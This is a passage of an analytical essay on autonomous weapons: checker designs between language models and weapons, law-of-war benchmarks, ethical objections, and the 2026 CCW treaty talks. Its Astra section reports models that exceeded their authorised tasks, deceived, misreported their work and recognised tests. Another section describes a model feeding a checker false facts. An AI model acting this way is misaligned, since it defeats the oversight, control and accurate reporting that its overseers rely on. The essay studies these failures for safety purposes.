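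Extra wording can also have the opposite of its intended effect. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) reports that four small models refused harmless requests in legally sensitive categories more often when the prompt included a claim of authority they could not verify. The effect was much weaker in German than in French. For an armed drone, refusing is usually the safer mistake, but an officer who adds "authorised by the brigade commander" to an order cannot be sure whether it will make the model more or less likely to comply.

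### Placing a checker between the model and the weapon

A separate checker doesn't rely on the model to obey:

1. The model proposes a strike in a fixed format that gives the target, weapon, aim point and time.
2. The checker collects the relevant facts from sources that the model cannot alter, such as a map of schools and a store of signed approvals.
3. It applies the rules to those facts.
4. It passes the command to the weapon or blocks it, and records the reason.

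This is close to Arkin's governor, with a language model as the controller. The rule about schools becomes:

Strike(*x*, *t*) is forbidden if a school lies within 500 metres of *x*, unless Approved(*x*, *t*).

The checker measures 300 metres, finds no approval for this launcher and blocks the strike, however persuasive the model's reasoning was. Engineers could prove that it will always block such a strike when its facts are correct. It will fail if a school moved into a church hall last week and nobody updated the map. It can also fail if the model supplies the facts, because the checker may approve the strike if the model labels the school a warehouse.

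People can write the formula themselves, or a model can translate the English rule for people to review. The model is faster, which matters to an army with hundreds of mission rules. But suppose the model writes Approved(*t*) instead of Approved(*x*, *t*). The checker then tests only whether the commander has approved any strike. If her 8:10 approval is still in force, it unlocks every launcher near a school.

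A tired reviewer could easily miss that mistake, so reviewers should test the formula on difficult cases as well as read it. They could also have two models translate the rule separately, then use a theorem prover to find a situation in which the translations differ. The prover might find the case of the second launcher, and the commander could then say in plain English which answer she wanted. This won't help if both models make the same mistake.

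There is little evidence about how well checkers placed between language models and real vehicles work. *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* (2026) reports tests in which language models commanded drones. In one mission, a server enforced a geofence, a boundary the drone may not cross. Under the main scoring rule, a model passed if the dangerous flight didn't happen, whether because the model declined the order or because the server blocked its command. A stricter rule counted only attempts that the server blocked.

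Of 1,037 trials, 123 failed under the main rule and 172 under the stricter one, which also counts the 49 trials in which a model declined. These totals appear to cover all the missions, so they don't show how often the geofence itself failed. The stricter rule is better for judging a checker, because a model that declines leaves the checker untested.

A checker is also limited by the rules people can write for it. Distances and approvals are easy to check, but "excessive" harm is not. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) suggests training small models to flag violations in larger models' plans. This could catch some errors that fixed rules would miss, but the checker would then also be a learned model, whose rules nobody could read.

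The best design probably combines the three methods. If a trained and instructed model proposes a forbidden strike in 5% of cases, and the checker misses 2% of those, one forbidden strike gets through in every 1,000 cases. That calculation assumes the two fail independently, but they will fail together if, for example, both use a map that omits a school.

### What models know about the law of war

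Johns and colleagues also tested how well models know military rules. They prepared 519 multiple-choice questions from the Pentagon's law of war manual, a Marine Corps text on rules of engagement and the American military's ethics regulation. Claude, GPT and Gemini models drafted the questions, and people checked them. The researchers report testing 21 models but list results for only 20. The best two, Gemini 2.0 and GPT-4o, averaged 95.4% across the categories, and the worst, Mistral 7B, averaged 81.1%. Each question had three options, so guessing would give about 33%. No model declined more than nine questions.

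One question on rules of engagement asks how much force a unit may use in self-defence against an opponent who has shown hostile intent. The correct answer says the force may exceed the hostile act in means and intensity, but its nature, duration and scope should not exceed what is required. Another question describes an attack likely to cause 15 civilian casualties, and the correct answer restates the rules on proportionality and precautions. The question does not ask whether 15 casualties would be excessive, which an autonomous weapon would have to decide.

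The models did worse on questions that required weighing values or applying proportionality under uncertainty. Some questions had nothing to do with force, including one about a senior officer's financial disclosure. Johns and colleagues warn that a high score is not evidence of readiness for autonomous use.

Models also refuse most requests that are plainly illegal. In *From Rogue to Safe AI*, Mavi, Găitan and Coronado (2025) asked eight models for help that would violate the law of war. According to *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), most of the models refused more than 90% of the 322 prompts, and the best refused more than 98%. A general safety instruction also improved the explanations that came with refusals. But these requests were overt, and the framework paper warns that similar results are not guaranteed in long or adversarial exchanges. Even a 98% refusal rate can be too low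 for a weapon. If the failures are independent, a model that faces 50 unlawful orders has a 64% chance of obeying at least one.

### Tests of targeting decisions

In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to recommend actions in 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, with the names removed. Many involved a legal problem, such as human shields or a military target beside a protected building. Three experts in military law wrote checklists, and three language models used them to judge the answers. Claude Opus 4.6 complied with the law in 92.0% of the opportunities to do so, GPT-5.4 Pro in 88.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 85.0%. Three large open models scored between 75.6% and 82.2%, and three small ones between 31.0% and 38.5%.

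The judges were themselves three of the nine models under test, so small differences near the top deserve little weight. The gap between the large and small models is too wide for that to explain. It matters because a drone without a radio link has to carry its model on board, where there is little room for a large one. Engineers often save more space by storing each of the model's numbers in fewer bits. Li and colleagues tested the effect on the small models:

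| Model | Legal compliance, 16-bit | Legal compliance, 4-bit | Decision quality, 16-bit | Decision quality, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini | 35.0% | 12.0% | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 38.5% | 14.5% | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 31.0% | 7.5% | 0.17 | 0.10 |

Compression cut decision quality, a measure of tactical skill from 0 to 1, by 21% to 45%, but cut legal compliance by 62% to 76%. Li and colleagues conclude that compression damages ethical restraints more than other abilities. The two scales are not directly comparable, and some of the failures may just be incoherent answers. Still, the overseers should test the compressed model that will fly, because results from the original may not apply to it. The small models were also slow, averaging 17 to 31 seconds per decision on a gaming laptop.

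A model's refusal rate was a poor indicator of its compliance with the law. GPT-5.4 Pro refused 18.4% of the scenarios and Claude Opus 4.6 refused 8.1%, yet Claude complied more often. The three closed commercial models refused scenarios linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, but no model refused the equally violent scenarios from the former Soviet region.

Li and colleagues attribute most violations to models not recognising that a legal constraint applied, because models that mentioned more of the relevant constraints broke fewer of them. This explanation is plausible, but more capable models may simply be better at both. The researchers also report that reasoning step by step before answering helped models avoid violations.

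*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) reports on 90 simulated crises, 30 each with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1. In each crisis, one model played six countries for 14 turns and chose up to three actions per country per turn from a list of 30. LLaMA attacked at least one civilian target in about two-thirds of its runs, GPT-4o in a third and Gemini in a sixth. A failure to recognize civilian targets can't explain these attacks, because the list openly named the targets, which included a refugee camp and a civilian hospital.

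LLaMA averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per run. That is only about 1.4% of the 252 actions a run allowed, but it was enough to produce a violation in most runs. The models' strikes also became more harmful as the crises went on. The average civilian toll assigned to a strike on a civilian or dual-use target rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones, an increase that a test made of single questions would miss.

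The models were playing governments in a game, so the results don't predict how often a drone would attack a hospital. The models are also older, but leading models from late 2026 still selected protected people in the Vals AI simulations, so the problem is not clearly solved in newer models.

### ASIMOV and the measurement of readiness

Before overseers can rely on such tests, they need to know whether the tests were hard enough. In January 2024, DARPA started a programme on this question with a call for proposals, *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024). According to the call, the programme aims to measure how ethically difficult a future use of autonomy would be and how ready a system is for it.

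In December 2024, DARPA announced that it had awarded seven contracts, each for a different approach (DARPA, 2024). *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy* (Military & Aerospace Electronics) reports an $8 million contract for COVAR, a Virginia company. Arizona State University and the University of New South Wales won a multiyear contract, according to *ASU researchers awarded DARPA contract to develop framework for measuring ethical readiness* (ASU News, 2025).

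Difficulty and readiness are worth measuring together, because a drone that handles 99% of desert cases correctly may still be unfit to operate near schools. A launcher alone in a desert is an easy case, while a launcher near a school is a hard one when the approval to strike is doubtful. In WARBENCH, even the best model's tactical score fell from 0.94 in open country to 0.80 in cities. With a good measure of difficulty, a commander could see that her mission is harder than anything in the tests.

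However, any such scale includes ethical judgements. For instance, someone has to decide whether a doubtful approval makes a case harder than 20 more civilians nearby would. Contractors can also train systems on a published benchmark, so a system's score may improve more than its behaviour in war.

It is unclear how far ASIMOV had progressed by November 2026. There appear to be no published results showing how an actual weapon scored, even on the readiness scale that Arkin, Wagner and colleagues proposed with DARPA funding.

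### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

Armies publish little about how their autonomous systems fail, so much of the evidence on reliability comes from civilian products. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reported that in internal tests the model tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor, and in some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done.

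The same model had become better at finishing difficult work. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to keep a model within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles. A missing approval is an obstacle for an armed drone near a school, so the persistence that helps an office assistant find a lost file could lead the drone to attack without permission.

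OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). In the company's own assessment, which thezvi quotes, the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. If a model behaves better in tests that it recognises, the results will overstate how well it behaves in use. An army that tests a model in simulated battles could overestimate how well it will behave in real ones for the same reason.

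These findings have little bearing on weapons now in use. GPT-6.1 Astra was a general-purpose model for complex tasks with many tools, whereas a drone's image classifier has no such freedom to exceed its task. The reports give no failure rates, and they don't show that the model would have attacked anyone. They do show that a leading developer can produce a model that is more capable than its predecessor but worse at staying within its authority. This is a strong reason not to rely on training alone to bind a weapon, but it isn't evidence against a separate checker that the model cannot alter or bypass.

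In the geofence tests, the experimenters judged each trial from the drone's telemetry and ignored the model's account. An army should do the same after a strike, because if the model misreports its work, its report could falsely state that the commander had approved the second launcher.

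## Should any machine decide to kill?

If engineers solved all these problems, their drone would never strike without required approval, never mistake a farmer for a soldier, and kill only people whom its overseers' code allows it to kill. Some critics would still want to ban it, because they think no machine should decide to kill or because they fear what governments would do with one that decided well.

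### Dignity

Heyns told the UN Human Rights Council in 2013 that machines lack "morality and mortality" and so should not have power over life and death. Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, made a similar claim in November 2026. Common Dreams' *UN Secretary-General Urges Global Mechanism to Address Threat of 'Killer Robots'* quotes him as saying that "machines cannot understand the value of human life". The argument has four steps:

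1. We respect a person we kill only if someone who understands what a life is has considered whether he should die.
2. A machine does not understand this. It compares sensor data with a stored profile.
3. When an autonomous weapon selects a man, nobody who understands what his life is has considered whether he should die.
4. The people who use the weapon therefore fail to respect him, even if the law allowed them to kill him.

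The philosopher Peter Asaro put the argument in legal terms in *On banning autonomous weapon systems* (2012), holding that people cannot legitimately delegate the decision to use lethal force to an automated process. A defendant convicted by a computer would have a similar complaint, even if a jury would have reached the same verdict.

In *Robots and Respect* (2016), Sparrow accepts that the practical case for autonomous weapons is stronger than critics usually admit, at least in some restricted settings, but he still thinks their use may be wrong in itself. He draws on Thomas Nagel's 1972 argument that even enemies must treat each other as persons. Sparrow doubts that a commander does this when a robot chooses whom to kill.

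A human attacker can also show mercy. During the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell held his fire when an enemy soldier ran past half-dressed, holding up his trousers with both hands. The man was a lawful target, and rules of engagement make no exception for a soldier in that state, so a robot that followed its code perfectly would have shot him.

Defenders of autonomous weapons reply that armies have long killed without considering each victim. A landmine kills whoever steps on it, and a gun crew shelling a map reference may never see the people there. Supporters of the dignity argument can answer that many people object to mines too, and that somebody decided to shell that position. But their argument also applies to weapons that most of them don't want to ban, such as an autonomous missile that selects a warship and kills sailors whom nobody has considered individually. If that is acceptable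 because the target is a ship, it is hard to see why the sailors' dignity should matter less than that of soldiers on foot.

The other reply is that robots might save lives. Suppose human pilots would kill 100 civilians in a campaign and robots would kill 60. If an army gave up the robots out of respect for its enemies, 40 more civilians would die, and they have dignity too. Another reply to Sparrow's version is that respect depends partly on convention, so people might one day see death by robot as no more insulting than death by artillery.

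A man still has some reason to object to being killed because he matched a profile, especially if the people who launched the weapon never asked who might match it. His objection seems weaker than the case for saving 40 lives. But no army has shown that its robots save anyone, and while that benefit is unproven, his objection can be reason enough not to use them.

### Moral judgement and the right reasons

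Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) made two further objections in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*. The first is that nobody can fully codify moral judgement. However long a list of rules is, someone with no moral understanding will sometimes apply it wrongly. They argue that good judgement requires abilities such as moral imagination or seeing a fact as a moral consideration. They think robots cannot have these abilities even in principle, so no robot can reproduce human moral judgement.

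Overseers can make a robot's code stricter than morality requires and tell the robot to hold its fire whenever the code does not clearly cover a case. A ban on all attacks on hospitals will sometimes give the wrong answer, but the mistake will be to spare a legitimate target. This approach works for most attack drones. It works less well for hospital robots, whose inaction can kill, and it doesn't help the man with the trousers, because the code clearly permits shooting him.

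Learned models complicate the objection because they need no written list of rules, and the best of them handled most of the legal problems in the WARBENCH scenarios correctly. Purves and his co-authors could reply that a model can match good verdicts without judging well. A learned model may also handle cases that written rules miss, but it is much harder for overseers to check.

The second objection would apply even if a robot's verdicts were always right. Imagine a soldier who hates an ethnic group and joins the army to kill its members. He follows every order and shoots only lawful targets. Most of us would still object to sending him, although he kills exactly the people a decent soldier would have killed. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser infer that the reasons for a killing matter as well as its result:

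1. Killing in war is morally deficient unless the killer acts for the right reasons.
2. A robot cannot act for the right reasons, because it has no moral reasons at all.
3. A robot's killings are therefore deficient in one respect, even if they are otherwise identical to a good soldier's.

The robot is closer to a soldier who feels nothing about killing than to one who hates his victims. This makes the objection milder, and those who raise it treat it as one consideration among others. They would prefer a human force to a robotic one if both would do equally well, but could prefer the robotic one if it would save enough lives.

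In *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, Robillard (2018) attacks the second premise. He thinks critics contradict themselves by treating the robot as making real decisions while denying that it is responsible for them. If the robot is only a tool, the decisions belong to the people and institutions behind it, and it is their reasons that matter. If it is a real agent, it could in principle have good reasons of its own.

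This is convincing when the overseers' reasons apply to the particular killing. Suppose a commander sends a drone to destroy the rocket launchers that have been shelling a town, and limits it to half an hour and one valley. Her reason, protecting the town, applies to anything the drone is likely to attack. If she instead sends it to patrol a whole province for a month, it may kill a crew that has never fired a shot and is driving home to surrender. It is doubtful that she had a reason for killing that crew, even though she had one for launching the drone.

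A commander of human soldiers also gives general orders, but her soldiers can add reasons when they see the enemy. A robot cannot, so its orders need to be narrower. The objection gives overseers a reason to limit the area, duration and targets of each mission, even if the robot never breaks its code.

### Easier wars and easier repression

Governments hesitate to start wars partly because their own soldiers may die. If robots take the soldiers' place, leaders stand to lose fewer votes and face less opposition, so they will fight some wars they would otherwise have avoided. Even if each robot strike kills fewer bystanders than a human one, the additional wars could kill more people than this saves.

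The American campaign in Libya in 2011, which included strikes by remotely piloted drones, shows how this can happen. A 1973 law requires presidents to end hostilities within 60 days unless Congress approves them. When the 60 days ran out, the Obama administration argued that the law did not apply, partly because American forces faced no serious threat of casualties.

The objection covers more than autonomous weapons, since pilots controlled the drones in this example. It would also apply to missiles and perhaps to body armour, and few people think armies should endanger their own soldiers to discourage politicians. Strawser himself argued in *Moral Predators* (2010) that states have a duty to use remote drones when they can do so without fighting less justly. Some wars are also worth fighting, and a government with robots might have intervened in the Rwandan genocide of 1994, which killed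 more than half a million people. The United States was reluctant to send troops there after 18 American soldiers died in Mogadishu in 1993.

Autonomy mainly reduces the number of people a government needs. A remote drone requires a pilot for each flight, whereas a few officers could launch thousands of autonomous ones. The objection is therefore strongest when a government uses autonomous weapons for repression. Robots would carry out criminal orders that some soldiers would refuse. The coup in Moscow in August 1991 collapsed partly because special forces refused to storm the parliament building.

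An ethical code does not solve this problem, because the government that wants to storm the building also chooses the code. Requiring the plotters to get the consent of hundreds of armed people would have protected the Russian parliament better than requiring only a password.

### What better machines would change

Some objections to autonomous weapons would disappear if the technology improved. An army could in principle show by testing that its drones no longer mistook civilians for combatants or missed signs of surrender. The objection from codifiability would also lose much of its practical force if a machine's verdicts matched those of good judges in many hard cases. But the objections from dignity and right reasons would remain however few errors machines made, because they concern what a machine is. The fear of easier war and repression grows as machines improve, since unreliable robots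 are of little use to an aggressor.

This difference affects what a law should ban. Manufacturers can comply with a ban on unpredictable weapons by making their weapons predictable, but a ban on weapons that target people still applies however accurate the weapons become.

The ICRC wants both bans, and its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) defends the ban on targeting people mostly on practical grounds. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not create a significant risk of attacks on civilians or on wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also expects police forces, armed groups and terrorists to acquire them. A government can accept these reasons without taking a position on dignity, but it could demand to reopen the question if the machines improved.

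### The case for a treaty and the case against

The law of war already applies to autonomous weapons, and states at the Geneva talks accept this. They disagree about whether they need further rules and whether those rules should be binding. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that the convention's protocols already cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers.

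Stop Killer Robots, an international campaign coalition, wants a treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and to restrict the rest. The ICRC would also limit the remaining weapons' targets to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. A bus carrying troops is a military objective only because of its use. It may be carrying children a few hours later, and a weapon launched before then might not detect the change.

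Supporters of a treaty think general rules leave too much open. The law of war does not specify how large an area a drone may search, or for how long. Austria told other states in September that different national interpretations could undermine the law. In a joint statement with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, Human Rights Watch (2026) also called for new law before autonomous weapons become entrenched in military practice. The ban on blinding lasers is an encouraging precedent, because states agreed to it in 1995, before the lasers were in wide use.

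Russia sees no convincing argument for new restrictions. Its delegate told a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that autonomous weapons can reduce the harm war causes, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He agreed that human control matters but wanted each state to decide what form it takes.

The United States also prefers national guidelines to binding international rules. In 2025 its delegation objected that "context-appropriate human judgment and control" was a new term and not a requirement of the law of war, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. It pointed out that states differ on what this and related terms, such as "human control", mean, and it wanted the talks to spell out existing law in detail. The criticism has some merit, because if a phrase can mean anything from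 approving every shot to signing a mission order, two states could sign the same treaty and still fight quite differently.

A treaty could also demand too much control. Singapore gave the example of a system that defends against incoming attacks within seconds, too fast for a person to intervene meaningfully. The ICRC largely accepts this point. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), another automatic transcript, its representative said that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in each attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly.

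Enforcement is a harder problem for the treaty's supporters. An autonomous drone and one that waits for an operator may differ only in their software, so a soldier could switch between the two modes with an update. Inspectors can't check software as easily as they can count missiles. A ban on targeting people would be somewhat easier to check than a general requirement of human control. If investigators recovered a list of target classes, as they did at Zaporizhzhia, and found "person" on it, they would have strong evidence of a violation. But an army that expected such inspections would encrypt its drones.

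States that kept to a treaty on autonomous weapons could also be at a disadvantage against those outside it. The United States, Russia and China never joined the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, and in 2025 five European countries that border Russia began to leave it. But the mine treaty led many other countries to destroy their stocks and made mines harder to justify publicly. A treaty on autonomous weapons could be worth having for similar reasons, even if it did little to restrain the strongest armies at first.

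### The text of September 2026

A group of government experts had worked since 2024 on "elements" that a future instrument might contain. Their chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, proposed stopping the clock on 4 September, the last official day, so they could finish. They reached consensus in the early hours of 5 September. Reuters reported in *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* that the text is not binding.

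In den Bosch later summarised the elements. They describe what a lethal autonomous weapon is, affirm that the law of war applies, require control and human judgement, list ways to reduce risks throughout a weapon's life, and address responsibility and accountability.

The delegates fought hardest over the human role. Earlier drafts had required "human judgment and control", which became "control and human judgment" in the final text. OhmyNews' *10년 끌다 30시간 벼락치기... AI 살상무기 문턱 낮아졌다*, an account by an observer from a South Korean peace group, reports that the United States wanted the change, with support from Britain, Israel, Japan and South Korea. Israel thought the old phrase suggested that people must control a weapon continuously while it operates. Egypt objected that with control first, a state might claim to comply simply by fitting safety devices to a machine.

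This dispute matters for machine ethics because an ethical governor is the kind of safety device that worried Egypt. If control could come entirely from software, a state could install a governor and claim that it had met the requirement. Ireland and Norway secured an additional sentence that makes this reading harder to defend. Under it, however states exercise control, "human beings need to exercise judgement to determine those measures necessary to ensure compliance" with the law of war, and need "to implement such measures in practice".

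The experts' text lost other provisions on the last day. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening it. The final version omits references to the design and development of weapons and to ethical considerations. It also drops the requirements of predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, and refers to the law of war instead of international law in general.

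Even after these cuts, states disagreed about what they had accepted. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the text creates no new legal duties and does not require constant direct human control. It also opposed using the text as a step towards a binding treaty. Austria considered the text well below expectations but good enough to start negotiating a treaty. According to Human Rights Watch, 76 states supported negotiations by then, including 70 of the convention's 128 parties.

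### The conference of November 2026

The convention's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November and ended early on 21 November. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that around 100 countries supported adopting binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. The convention works by consensus, so one determined opponent could have blocked the plan.

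The conference instead gave the experts two years to develop an instrument. According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, the participants settled on "develop" because some delegations had refused to accept "negotiate". The experts can recommend whether the result should become a binding protocol, but their mandate does not guarantee that it will.

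Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible, Anews reported. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted states to conclude one by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted the missed opportunity, and Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down".

The choice between "develop" and "negotiate" probably matters less than the consensus rule. Even under a mandate to negotiate, any state could have blocked the resulting treaty. Supporters could instead take their case to the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. In October, 163 states in its First Committee, which handles disarmament, backed a resolution calling for the negotiation of an instrument. Russia has said that discussing the subject elsewhere would be counterproductive, but it would also lose its veto if the talks moved. A treaty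 written without the main military powers would come sooner and could be stricter, but the armies most likely to use these weapons would be free to ignore it.

### What the elements would require of a robot with a code

If states made the September elements binding as written, an army would first have to find out whether its robot was covered. The chair explained on the last day that the definition depends on what a system can do, whatever it was designed for. A drone with an autonomous mode would therefore count even if its makers sold it as an operator's tool.

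The definition excludes systems that attack a "specific group of targets" chosen by people. Pakistan, the ICRC and others feared that an army might describe a group by its appearance, such as people in khaki carrying long objects, and claim that its machine was merely attacking that group. They asked for "group of specific targets" instead, but did not get it. In den Bosch said for the record that "specific group of targets" means a group that the people planning or carrying out the attack have identified themselves, such as a particular formation. According to the United Nations transcript, a system that makes its own selection from a class of targets is not excluded.

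On that reading, a drone that follows one identified column of tanks might fall outside the rules, while a drone that searches a district for any tank would be covered. The swarm whose target tanks scatter before it arrives is still a borderline case. The chair's explanation should help settle such cases, but it is not part of the definition.

Even if a covered robot had a good code, people would have to judge before each attack which measures were necessary in those circumstances, and then carry them out. The overseers might decide that the robot's governor was one such measure and that they also needed a smaller search area, a shorter flight or a way to abort. They couldn't leave the whole judgement to rules written a year earlier, because the people who wrote them couldn't have known who would be in the area at the time of the attack. A robot without a radio link would not necessarily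 be illegal, but its users would have to do all of this before launch.

Before the final text was adopted, Human Rights Watch (2026) urged states to keep two measures from the draft. The first would let only a human change a system's targets and mission parameters, and the second would require a way to deactivate the system. The first would rule out a language model that decided a ban on strikes near schools did not apply on Saturdays. It might also affect robots whose ethical principles continue to change after approval. The drones launched at Zaporizhzhia, which nobody could switch off in flight, would have had trouble meeting the second. A provision on mission parameters was apparently still in the text on the final evening, because Türkiye stated then that the provision did not prevent a weapon from acting autonomously within limits a person had approved.

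The elements would place few restrictions on how the robot reaches its decisions. In den Bosch said that people must be able to understand a weapon's use and its anticipated effects in different circumstances. Extensive testing might meet this requirement even if nobody could explain an individual decision, so an army could rely on a learned model without anything like a proof. Because the elements no longer require traceability, the robot might not have to keep the detailed records that investigators would need after a wrongful death.

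The text would also allow a robot to hunt people, provided that its users complied with the law of war. The ICRC's additions would change that with two rules that programmers could write fairly easily. Let Person(*x*) mean that the target profile for *x* represents a person, and MilitaryByNature(*x*) that *x* is something like a tank or a military radar:

For every object *x* and time *t*, if Person(*x*) or ¬MilitaryByNature(*x*), then O(¬Attack(*x*, *t*)).

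A robot under these rules would never have to decide whether a man on a roof with a telephone was directing mortar fire, or whether a wounded soldier was still fighting. It would still have to detect people, because civilians might be standing near the tank and its crew might be trying to surrender. Its army could not send autonomous drones against infantry in a trench, even though the drones might identify targets there quite accurately. That loss seems acceptable until somebody publishes error rates that could justify the greater risk.
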